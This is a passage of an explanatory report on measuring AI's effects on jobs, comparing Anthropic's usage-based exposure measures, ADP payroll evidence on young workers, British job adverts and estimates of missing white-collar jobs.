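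### How AI companies sort conversations into tasks

AI companies have hour-by-hour records of what people ask AI to do, which no statistical agency has. Anthropic has published summaries of its records since early 2025 as the Anthropic Economic Index. It removes identifying details from a sample of conversations. Software then converts each conversation and each O*NET task description into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and assigns each conversation to the closest task. Anthropic publishes only aggregate figures, such as the share of conversations assigned to each task.

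Anthropic (2026) explained in January that it now also has Claude answer set questions about the anonymised transcripts, such as whether the user was working, studying or doing something personal, and how much freedom the user gave Claude. An AI model can do this for a very large number of conversations without staff reading them.

The records cover people who use Claude directly and businesses that connect their own software to it through an API. These records can show changes very quickly. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and fell sharply on 16 April. No official labour statistic is nearly as fast. But the public sees the results only when Anthropic publishes them, and in mid-November Anthropic's index page still listed 26 June as the date of its last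 update.

The software that sorts conversations by task also makes mistakes. Yin and Ogut cite research by Alexander Bick and colleagues, who found that software assigned more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations to editing written documents, though only 1.6 per cent of workers are in occupations that list this task. When Bick and colleagues compared task shares from chat records with those from a survey of workers, the correlation was below 0.4, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

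A conversation's task also does not reveal the user's job. A manager who asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet shows up in the records as some other kind of worker. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, managers made up 23 per cent of respondents, but only 4 per cent of Claude sessions involved management tasks.

### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, combined exposure scores with records of actual use. They counted a task as covered only if Eloundou and colleagues had rated it 0.5 or 1 and Claude's records showed enough work-related use for it. Tasks that users had fully automated got full weight, and tasks that people did together with Claude got half. The economists then averaged the results for each occupation, weighting each task by the time workers spend on it.

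Suppose the records show companies having Claude answer the claims clerk's letters without a person involved, clerks writing notes with its help, and no use of it for the clerk's other three tasks. The letters contribute 20 points and the notes 5, so the clerk's observed exposure is 25 per cent. If teachers use Claude as an assistant for all their marking and planning, their score falls from 45 to 22.5 per cent, and the clerk's score is again slightly higher.

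The two measures differ widely. In computer and mathematical occupations, an LLM could theoretically speed up 94 per cent of tasks, but observed exposure was 33 per cent. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75 per cent, ahead of customer service representatives. About 30 per cent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero on this measure. Some of the gap comes from law and habit more than from technology. For example, the 2023 scale gives its highest score to authorising drug refills, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen anyone use Claude for it.

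As a check, they compared the scores with BLS projections of job growth to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 points lower for every additional 10 points of observed exposure, while the 2023 ratings alone showed no such link. They acknowledge that this is weak support and note that the government's past forecasts were little better than extending existing trends.

### The test for unemployment and hiring

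Massenkoff and McCrory then looked for displacement in the CPS, the main US household survey. They compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to the 30 per cent who had none. Unemployment in the two groups had followed much the same path since the pandemic. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the rate among exposed workers rose slightly relative to the others, but by too little to distinguish from no change.

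They estimate that the test could detect a rise of about 1 percentage point in unemployment among exposed workers relative to unexposed workers. The exposed group is a quarter of the American workforce, or about 40 million people, so around 400,000 of them could lose their jobs and stay unemployed before the test detected a change. The test would easily detect a white-collar recession that doubled unemployment among exposed workers from 3 to 6 per cent. It would miss losses that hit exposed and unexposed workers equally, because it measures only the difference between them.

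Unemployment is a late indicator, for the reasons given in the first section, so the paper also examines hiring. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the share starting a job in an unexposed occupation each month stayed at about 2 per cent. The share starting a job in a highly exposed occupation began to fall behind in 2024, by about half a percentage point. On average since ChatGPT's release, the rate for highly exposed occupations was 14 per cent lower than in 2022, a drop that was only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such drop.

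This fits the idea that firms cut recruitment first, but there are other explanations. Young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, gone back to education or found different work, and surveys often record job changes inaccurately. TechInformed reported that the first version of the chart had its two labels swapped, so for three days it appeared to show hiring falling in the unexposed occupations.

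Anthropic has presented this work as an early-warning system, according to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector*. The usage data allow a better choice of which workers to compare, but both tests rely on the household survey for their results, so the tests cannot reveal job losses any sooner than that survey does. Massenkoff warned Axios that the effects of Chinese import competition in the early 2000s took years to show clearly in the data, and that economists still argue about them.

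### What Anthropic has found since

In July 2026 McCrory repeated the unemployment comparison with newer official data and again found that unemployment had not worsened for exposed workers relative to others (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, Fortune). He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the next year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. McCrory's data don't support that forecast so far, but they don't refute it either, because it runs until 2030.

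In October 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues) reported that junior staff made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hires. Their share fell from nearly 30 to 9 per cent after March 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relied on the Guardian's account. A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer junior hires, since a fast-growing company can hire more juniors while its senior hiring grows even faster. Anthropic is also an extreme case, because by August its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) were logging six hours for every hour its employees worked.

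The following month, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) described 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. One had cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90 per cent.

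These interviews are compatible with McCrory's finding, because a company can hire fewer people without raising the unemployment figures. But the interviewees were customers of the company that interviewed them, and had already chosen to buy AI. Their answers show how displacement could happen without layoffs, but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

Outside researchers have drawn other conclusions from the same usage records. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, and no detectable effect on employment. The decline was largest among low earners. Claude's records generally have the least data on low-paid work, so this result needs confirming with another company's data.

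### The data from OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft have also published usage data. The table draws mainly on Yin and Ogut's description of the three companies' releases.

| Company | Records | Occupational detail | Who the users are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude conversations and business API traffic; five releases covering December 2024 to February 2026, and another in June 2026 | Tasks and detailed occupations | Heavily weighted towards computing |
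| Microsoft | About 200,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant from September 2024 | Detailed occupations, each scored from 0 to 1 | Closest to the workforce, though still some way off |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT conversations | 22 broad groups | Not comparable for detailed occupations |

OpenAI's public data on ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, are the least useful for an observatory because they sort jobs into broad groups that can combine jobs with very different prospects. Microsoft's data are more detailed and come from more typical users, but the sample is from September 2024, so it can't show what has changed since. Only Anthropic has released detailed data repeatedly, which is probably why so much research relies on them.

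Records of AI use depend on the product they come from as well as the company. The Decoder reported that Anthropic analysed 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. About half were for business operations or writing. Software development made up only a small share because programmers mostly use a different Anthropic product, so a researcher with only the Cowork data would wrongly conclude that programmers hardly use AI.

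### Whether one company's users can stand for the workforce

Yin and Ogut provide the most thorough criticism of these measures. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 per cent of US employment but accounted for 32 per cent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 per cent of business traffic. Food preparation workers make up 8.8 per cent of employment and produced 0.7 per cent of the conversations. The mix of users also changes over time. Between Anthropic's first and fifth releases, about 42 per cent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Anthropic launched a popular programming tool in that period, so some of these occupations may have moved because of the new product rather than changes in their work.

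To find out how much this matters, they ran the same analysis ten times on 13.1 million records from a large Census Bureau survey, changing only the source of the exposure scores. In all ten versions, higher exposure was linked to lower employment after 2022, but the largest effect was 1.9 times the smallest. Scores from Anthropic's first release implied a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points for a typical step up in exposure, while scores from the fifth release implied a fall of 0.22 points.

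They then rebuilt Massenkoff and McCrory's measure separately from Claude's consumer conversations and from its business traffic. The consumer version showed a significant fall in employment, while the business version showed a rise that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Finally, they adjusted the scores to weight each occupation by its share of the workforce. This removed 93 per cent of the effect for the Anthropic measure, and what remained was not statistically significant. It removed 42 per cent of the effect for Microsoft's measure, which remained significant.

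There are two reasonable replies. First, Massenkoff and McCrory count a task as covered once its use passes a threshold, so a tenfold surge in programming conversations should change their scores less than it would change a measure based on shares of conversations. Yin and Ogut describe the version they rebuilt as that kind of measure. The threshold only partly solves the problem, since tasks done by people who rarely use Claude may never reach it. Second, the adjustment introduces its own bias by multiplying each score by the occupation's share of employment. Large occupations therefore rise in the ranking even if AI could do no more of each worker's job than in smaller ones, which may be partly why cashiers end up near the top.

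Massenkoff and McCrory say their method could include other companies' usage data. That would be the best remedy, but it depends on companies releasing comparably detailed data, which so far is voluntary.

### Automated use and the company's own interest

Chat records are also weakest where displacement seems most likely. When a business automates a process, it usually sends requests through an API, with no worker typing. Anthropic now includes this traffic, but only what it receives directly, which leaves out companies that reach Claude through another provider. Long automated jobs also leave few records relative to their importance. When people wrote a blog post in Claude's chat products, the typical conversation took 13 rounds, while in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the typical session contained a single instruction. Anthropic acknowledged in June that chat transcripts no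 longer fully capture how people use AI, and it has begun to publish results separately by product and to classify what each conversation produces.

Displaced workers disappear from records of AI use. A translator who uses Claude every day adds to Claude's usage count for translation. If her agency replaces her with a rival company's automated system, that count falls, and an observatory that treated the fall as good news would be mistaken. For this reason, Yin and Ogut conclude that usage data are better for measuring how AI helps its users than whom it replaces.

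Anthropic also sells the product it is measuring. It could gain from showing that its models are powerful, but also from reassuring governments that they are not destroying jobs, so the direction of any bias isn't obvious. In October the Guardian quoted researchers who questioned the motives behind the report on Anthropic's own hiring, which appeared shortly before an expected stock market listing. In Anthropic's favour, it publishes its scores by task and occupation, which allowed both Yin and Ogut and the Apollo economists to test them and reach conclusions Anthropic had not. McCrory has also contradicted his own chief executive in public. But outsiders can't check how the software sorted the original conversations, and Anthropic decides what to release and when.

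None of these sources counts lost jobs, so an observatory should use them to choose where to look, then check employment records to see what happened there. Occupations that rank high on several measures are the safest choices. Customer service representatives, for instance, rank second on Massenkoff and McCrory's list and stay near the top after Yin and Ogut's adjustment, while statistical assistants fall 340 places. Yin and Ogut found that if a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund were allocated by the unadjusted ranking, 39 per cent of the money would go to occupations that the adjusted ranking did not identify as exposed.

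## Employment records and job advertisements

Exposure scores and usage records help an observatory decide which occupations to watch, and payroll records can show what is happening to jobs there. The most influential payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. In their August 2026 revision, with data to June, they find no widespread loss of jobs to AI. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed ones.

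Researchers using household surveys, Danish registers and job adverts have found smaller effects, no effect, or effects they attribute to other causes. They disagree mainly about how large the fall is outside ADP's clients and how much of it AI caused.

### The payroll sample

ADP runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use only firms that were clients in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at any time. This prevents a client's move to another payroll company from looking like a mass layoff. It also leaves out firms that opened or closed in those years, but the results are similar when the researchers include them.

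ADP's records cover workers' ages, base pay and job titles. About 30 per cent of the records have no title, and the researchers fill these gaps where they can with the same worker's title from another month. They then rank occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings of exposure to AI and split them into fifths.

These fifths contain equal numbers of occupations but very unequal numbers of people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where the three researchers work, publishes a monthly dashboard from a similar sample. In November 2022 the most exposed fifth had 38.3 per cent of the workers in that sample, and the least exposed had 6.4 per cent. Any estimate comparing these two fifths therefore depends heavily on the small, least exposed group, whose workers are mostly in manual, cleaning and care work.

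The sample doesn't mirror the American workforce because it has too many large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers, and too few shops, hotels and restaurants. It also has a larger share of people in exposed occupations than national surveys do. Outsiders can't rerun the analysis because the payroll records are confidential, but anyone can download the lab's monthly results by occupation.

### How the researchers get to 19 per cent

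Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others.

About half of the gap is an actual fall, and the other half is growth that didn't happen. Measuring the second half requires assuming that, without AI, the exposed occupations would have followed the same path as the less exposed ones. That is a strong assumption, since the less exposed group includes home health aides, and demand for them depends on how many old people need care, which has little to do with demand for software.

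Older workers provide the best support for the comparison. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent, similar to the growth in the others. If demand for the exposed occupations had fallen overall, their older workers should have been affected too. This evidence isn't conclusive, because firms facing weak demand also tend to stop recruiting before they dismiss experienced staff.

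The headline figure does not measure the same thing in every version. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 13 per cent in August 2025 and 16 per cent that November, both from a model that compares workers within the same firm. The 19 per cent figure is a plain comparison of growth rates. By that measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it widened by about 4 points in eleven months.

The effect on total employment is small. Across all ages, employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth. Even among 22- to 25-year-olds, total employment fell by only 1.9 per cent because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses.

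### Fewer hires, and little change in pay

Employment in an occupation can fall because fewer people join or because more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure both over twelve months, as a share of the headcount a year earlier. Since 2022 both rates have fallen at every age, in exposed and unexposed jobs. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of jobs as in the least exposed, the opposite of what a wave of layoffs would produce. The employment gap between these groups comes from hiring, which fell further for young people in exposed jobs.

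Pay has barely moved, and an observatory that relied on wages or layoffs would have detected almost nothing. Real base pay for young new recruits shows no clear link to AI exposure, and among people who stayed with the same firm it grew only slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed occupations, so they could miss some adjustment.

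The researchers also used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to test whether the type of AI use matters. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10 per cent for each increase of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) in the share of use that automates tasks. The fall was about 4 per cent at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero over 50. Use that assists workers had no significant link to employment among young workers and a small positive one among those over 40. Claude's users are unrepresentative, as Yin and Ogut showed, but the result held when the researchers replaced the March 2025 data with three later releases. Higher interest rates do not easily explain this pattern.

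### Comparing workers inside the same firm

Young people in exposed jobs may simply work for firms that have had a bad few years. To allow for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the following model for each age group:

log E[y(f,q,t)] = α(f,q) + β(f,t) + γ(q,t)

Here y is the number of workers in firm f, exposure fifth q and month t. α is the firm's usual staffing in that fifth, and β is the effect of anything that changed the firm's employment of the whole age group that month, such as a lost contract. After accounting for both, γ measures how much faster or slower employment in each fifth grew than in the least exposed fifth at the same firm.

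If an insurer cut its young staff by 10 per cent in every kind of job, β would account for the whole cut and γ would be zero. If it cut only its young claims clerks, γ would measure the difference between them and, say, its young cleaners.

The table gives γ for workers aged 22 to 25 in log points, which are close to percentages when values are this small. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.

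| Version and firms | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 paper, larger firms only | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −10.5 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026 paper, same filter | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026 paper, minimal filter | −6.8 (p = 0.03) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

With the same filter, the estimate for the most exposed fifth more than halved between the two versions and is no longer statistically significant, even though the plain gap widened. The researchers attribute this mainly to better matching of job titles to exposure scores and to filling in missing titles. A result this sensitive to how job titles are coded deserves less weight than the headline figure suggests. Oddly, the second most exposed fifth fell further than the most exposed.

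The gap between the most and least exposed fifths in the same panel is 19 points, but only about a third of it remains when the comparison is made within firms. Much of the gap must therefore come from differences between firms. AI may still have contributed to those differences, because β would absorb the effect if a company used AI to justify a freeze on all junior recruitment.

### Interest rates, over-hiring, remote work and education

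The effects of generative AI are hard to isolate because other changes happened around the same time. Interest rates had started rising in March 2022, technology companies were about to cut staff they had hired during the pandemic, and many offices had switched to remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test each of these explanations in turn by adding it to a comparison of occupations. The table shows how far employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth, at firms in the data since 2018.

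| What the comparison allows for | Gap |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Share of adverts that offer remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three together | −8 points, not statistically significant |

Iscenko and Millet (2026), in a critique for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, questioned how the original study treated interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded with an existing measure of how strongly each occupation's employment reacts to rate rises. By that measure, occupations exposed to AI are, if anything, less sensitive, because construction and similar work reacts most. But the measure uses shocks from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it may understate the effect of high rates on software firms. The timing is a better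 reply, since the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

Over-hiring in the technology sector looks like a weak explanation for the whole pattern. The gap stayed at 19 points in the panel that starts in 2021 when the researchers excluded all computer occupations, and it fell only to 17 when they excluded technology firms. These results also weaken the case that the 2022 change in the tax treatment of software costs explains the pattern.

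Pandemic hiring more broadly is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because the exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed fifth, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth rose about 13 points above its 2018–19 level by mid-2020. It then fell back, reached the old level around November 2022, and has since dropped another 17 points. A simple correction should have stopped in late 2022. It could overshoot, but three and a half years is a long time for that. Frank and colleagues (2026) found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't account for the start of the decline.

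Lambert and Schindler (2026) make the strongest case that remote work explains the fall in junior hiring. In data from online professional profiles and job adverts, they found that junior hiring fell in occupations exposed to AI, but that remote work could explain the fall. One possible reason is that junior staff are harder to train when their colleagues are at home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same model on ADP's records and found that including remote work strengthened the link with AI exposure. By 2025, each standard deviation of AI exposure went with a drop of 1.06 points in the junior share of new hires compared with 2019, or 1.52 points once the model included remote work. The model also gives a difference of 0.59 points between 2018 and 2019, before generative AI was in use, so part of the 1.52 may be ordinary variation. The two teams also define "junior" differently, one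 by the seniority of the role and the other by age. Remote work remains a possible explanation until someone tests both definitions on both datasets.

Allowing for education makes the biggest difference. Exposed jobs tend to need a degree, and in occupations where more than 70 per cent of workers have one, young people's employment has fallen by similar amounts in more and less exposed jobs. If AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger estimate of 18 points is closer to the truth. If graduates face some separate problem, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller estimate of 9 points is better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the two as the ends of a range. In support of their case, the gap also appears in occupations where few workers have degrees, and there it extends to workers up to the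 age of 30.

A slow job market could also produce some of the pattern without AI. When firms hire and dismiss fewer people, those who already have jobs keep them and new entrants lose out. Graduates start work later, so a hiring slowdown may hit exposed occupations hardest at the ages in the study. The researchers reply that 18 to 21-year-olds and jobs without degree requirements show a similar gap. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

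### The monthly readings

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP now update the main comparisons every month in the Canaries Dashboard, which covers 25,000 firms and more than 730 occupations. The table combines the average from the lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) with two monthly readings from ADP's chief economist.

| Period | Ages 22–25, most exposed jobs | Ages 22–25, least exposed jobs |
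| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2022 to April 2026, yearly average | −3.8% | +2.0% |
| Year to June 2026 | −4.3% | Flat |
| Year to July 2026 | −3.0% | Flat |

Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that July was the 34th month in a row of decline from a year earlier. The fall was 2.1 per cent for workers aged 26 to 30 in highly exposed jobs.

The table also shows that the gap between the two groups' yearly growth rates has narrowed. It has averaged almost 6 percentage points since late 2022, but was only 3 or 4 in the latest readings. Young people in exposed jobs are still falling behind, though more slowly, because growth has stopped in the least exposed jobs. Employment in the exposed jobs has not recovered. The dashboard's figures for women show a similar pattern. Over the most recent year, employment of young women fell by 5.4 per cent in the most exposed jobs and by 3.6 per cent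 in the least exposed. An observatory that published only the gap could therefore report an improvement while both groups lost jobs.

The dashboard's speed is its best feature for early warning. Richardson published the June figure in July, about as fast as the government publishes the household survey, and from a far larger sample of young workers. But the first version of the study appeared almost two years after the yearly decline began in October 2023. Anyone who raised an alert in 2023 might also have wrongly blamed AI. In a February 2026 update described on the dashboard page, the researchers found that with the broadest set of controls the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain the earlier part.

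### How the fall looks in national data

The American Community Survey (ACS), the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, can be used to check ADP's sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the two sources from 2022 to 2024, the latest year available. In ADP's records, employment growth among 22 to 25-year-olds was 13.2 points lower in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. In the ACS it was 2.2 points lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −5.5 to +1.1. The ACS estimate is therefore compatible with no gap, and ADP's figure lies far outside the ACS confidence interval.

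The disagreement between ADP and the ACS comes mostly from education, health and public administration, where ADP shows a gap of 7 points against exposed workers and the ACS shows one of about 25 points in their favour. In professional services, information and finance, the gap is similar in both sources, at 23 points in ADP and 21 in the ACS. Part of the disagreement may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey, because an unweighted count of respondents raises the overall ACS gap to 4.7 points.

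The comparison suggests that young people have lost ground in office-based industries, and that some of those whom banks and software firms no longer recruit may have found jobs exposed to AI in hospitals, schools or government. The researchers raise the possibility that young workers moved to employers outside the sample. If they did, the payroll figures overstate the damage to young people as a group.

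Census Bureau economist Tucker (2026) used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which come from the LEHD wage records. The indicators don't include occupations, so Tucker compared industries by state. Early-career hiring fell in AI-exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, although some of the trend may have started earlier. This supports the direction of the ADP result but doesn't confirm its size.

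Studies of all workers together mostly find little or no effect of AI on employment. The Yale Budget Lab's 2026 tracking updates, which also rely on the household survey, show little relationship between exposure and total employment, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary. A follow-up that allowed for underlying differences between exposed and unexposed occupations found the same. Johnston and Makridis (2026) found that employment grew faster in more exposed sectors through 2024.

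Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in unemployment in the summer of 2026, when new graduates entered the job market. Using the same household survey, they compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group. Including graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't counted as looking raised the rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but there was still no significant rise in 2026. They found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations where remote work is common.

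These findings conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to. Graduates who settle for hotel work don't raise the unemployment rate, but they widen the gap in ADP's data if the hotel is an ADP client. The survey's sample is also too small to reveal a moderate rise in unemployment.

### Firms that adopt AI and firms that don't

Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't link their data to firms' adoption of AI because ADP removes the firms' names. As a partial substitute, they grouped states by use of Claude relative to the size of their labour force. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19 per cent in the states that use Claude most, and the fall was smallest in the states that use it least. But the states that use it most probably also have many technology employers, which did much of the pandemic hiring, so the comparison adds only a little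 evidence that AI caused the fall.

Denmark has better records for this purpose because its registers let researchers link workers to their employers across the country. The British government cited an earlier finding by Humlum and Vestergaard of no effect on earnings or hours. In 2026 they returned to the question and, according to the Stanford lab's summary, found the same pattern by age as in the US, with young people in exposed occupations losing ground. But the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI.

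If AI were replacing junior staff, the firms that promoted it should have cut more of them than other firms did. They didn't, which is probably the most serious evidence against AI as the main cause of the cuts. AI could still be the main cause, because staff may use it without encouragement, and a firm might stop recruiting because it expects to adopt AI later. A firm that adopts AI may also win clients from one that doesn't, and the firm that loses clients may then recruit less.

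In contrast to the Danish study, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) found in American résumés and job adverts that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. They also found that adverts for junior posts increasingly left out the tasks AI can do. However, pressure to cut costs might lead a firm both to adopt AI and to stop recruiting juniors, so adoption may not have caused the fall. Danish and American employers may well behave differently, but the two studies also measure adoption differently, so the contrasting results don't show that the country matters.

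### British job adverts

A vacancy normally comes before a hire, so job adverts should change before payrolls do. In Britain, vacancies have nearly halved since their 2022 peak. In *Canaries in the column?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Schlicht examined whether vacancies fell more in jobs more exposed to AI. She combined several exposure scores, recalculated them for British jobs, and compared them with official data on online adverts from 2023 to early 2026.

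Adverts fell by 15 per cent in the most exposed third of occupation groups, 10 per cent in the middle third and 6 per cent in the least exposed. Adverts for customer service fell by 23 per cent and those for administrative work by 22 per cent. Across the 26 occupation groups, the rank correlation between exposure and growth in adverts was −0.70, where −1 would mean that more exposed groups always had lower growth.

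When Schlicht compared industries instead of occupations, the relationship disappeared (+0.08). She attributes this to the mix of very different jobs within industries. Professional services, for example, includes both accountants and building maintenance staff. This is plausible, and it suggests that American vacancy statistics, which are not broken down by occupation, could miss the pattern entirely. But the same explanation would also seem natural if the link with AI were not real, so it needs a direct test.

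Schlicht doesn't attribute the fall to AI. She lists pandemic over-hiring, an energy shock, a higher minimum wage, higher employer taxes and remote work as other possible causes, and notes that finance, technology and professional services changed most in both remote work and AI. The data are also a weak test of whether exposed occupations were already following a different trend, because the advert series starts in 2018 and gives only one year of pre-pandemic growth rates.

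Schlicht's figures point in the same direction as the McKinsey analysis in the British government's January assessment, though another study cited there found that the gap later closed. She recommends watching whether employment falls after vacancies do.

### What a job advert measures

Employers sometimes post job adverts that don't correspond to new jobs. Some advertise jobs they don't intend to fill soon, to collect CVs, find out what pay candidates expect, or appear to be growing. Others advertise posts they have already promised to internal candidates.

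AI could make job adverts an even less reliable measure of hiring because it makes them easier to write. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Wiles and Horton (2025), who found that this can lead employers to post more jobs that they are less intent on filling. Suppose a recruiter once made 80 hires for every 100 adverts and now makes 60. If the number of adverts stays the same, hiring has fallen by a quarter, and an observatory that tracks only adverts would miss the fall. The error would be largest in the occupations whose employers use AI most.

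Adverts can also exaggerate a decline in hiring. A company might post one advert for twenty call-centre jobs, or stop using a job board and recruit through its own staff. The same vacancy may appear on several sites, and data companies have to guess which copies to remove, so a change in their method can look like a change in the market. Small firms often recruit by word of mouth. Jobs in restaurants or on building sites may never appear online, so adverts cover office work better than manual work. A change in the mix of employers on a site can alter the comparison between exposed and unexposed jobs even if hiring has not fallen in either group.

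Like job adverts, online professional profiles are an imperfect record of employment, because people choose whether to create a profile and when to update it. Payroll records avoid these problems because an employer has to pay real people. Adverts are still useful because they are early and detailed, but an observatory should check any fall in adverts against actual hires before treating it as a loss of jobs.

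### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In a report, the Burning Glass Institute, an American labour research organisation, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, tried to count the jobs that employers never created. Irwin and Brown (2026) covered it for Axios in November in *1m+ missing jobs*. The US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million it would have had if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path.

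The figure depends on how far the old growth rate would have continued. The table keeps actual employment at 31.9 million and changes only the assumed path. The two middle rows slow the growth rate for each of the seven years since 2019.

| Assumed path | Expected jobs | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of 2005–19 continues | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| Growth is 0.25 points a year slower | 32.8 million | 0.9 million |
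| Growth is 0.5 points a year slower | 32.3 million | 0.4 million |
| Employment stays at its April 2023 level | 32.6 million | 0.7 million |

If trend growth had slowed by about two-thirds of a point a year, there would be no shortfall. An ageing population alone might explain some slowing, because fewer people are of working age. The choice of years also matters. A trend line fitted to 2005 to 2019 covers the financial crisis and the long recovery after it, and one starting in 2010 would probably be steeper.

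White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, a figure that doesn't depend on estimating a trend. The fall is more striking because the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. But April 2023 is a high starting point because it came soon after the pandemic hiring boom. It was also only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few employers could have reorganised their work around it. According to the report itself, interest rates and the end of the hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

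Their figures on adverts are more modest. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–26 average, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. If entry-level posts normally made up 20 per cent of adverts, their share would have fallen to between 18.4 and 19.4 per cent. A change this small could come from employers rewording their requirements.

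### Why the studies disagree

Age explains most of the apparent conflict between the payroll study and the studies of total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up about 7 per cent of the dashboard's sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed fifths. The 11 per cent decline in their employment would lower total employment in exposed occupations by only about 0.7 per cent over three and a half years. The Yale Budget Lab could easily miss a change that small, so we would expect its result even if Brynjolfsson and colleagues were entirely right.

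The ADP and ACS estimates, by contrast, cover the same ages and years, so the gap between them is a real disagreement about size. The ADP panel consists mainly of larger firms that survived for years, while the ACS covers everyone, including people at new firms and in the public sector. The ACS therefore deserves more weight in estimating how young Americans as a whole are doing, despite its wide margins of error. ADP's records are more useful for spotting early trouble in office-based industries, where the two sources agree, because they are available sooner and are more precise.

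Differences in method matter most when judging the cause. Comparing occupations gives a gap of 18 points, allowing for education halves it, and comparing workers within the same firm leaves about 7. Each step removes some influences other than AI and possibly some of AI's own effect. The Danish evidence suggests that AI's share of what remains could be small, while the link with automated use and the lack of a comparable gap among older workers suggest that it isn't zero. A cautious reading is that junior hiring in exposed office jobs has fallen and AI probably contributed, but nobody can yet say whether it caused most of the fall or a small part.

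Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that frequent records of every job in the country, with each worker's age and occupation, would help most in measuring the size of AI's effects on employment. Some American states are already building part of this dataset by asking employers to add job titles to their wage records.

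## Unemployment claims, layoff notices and stated reasons for job cuts

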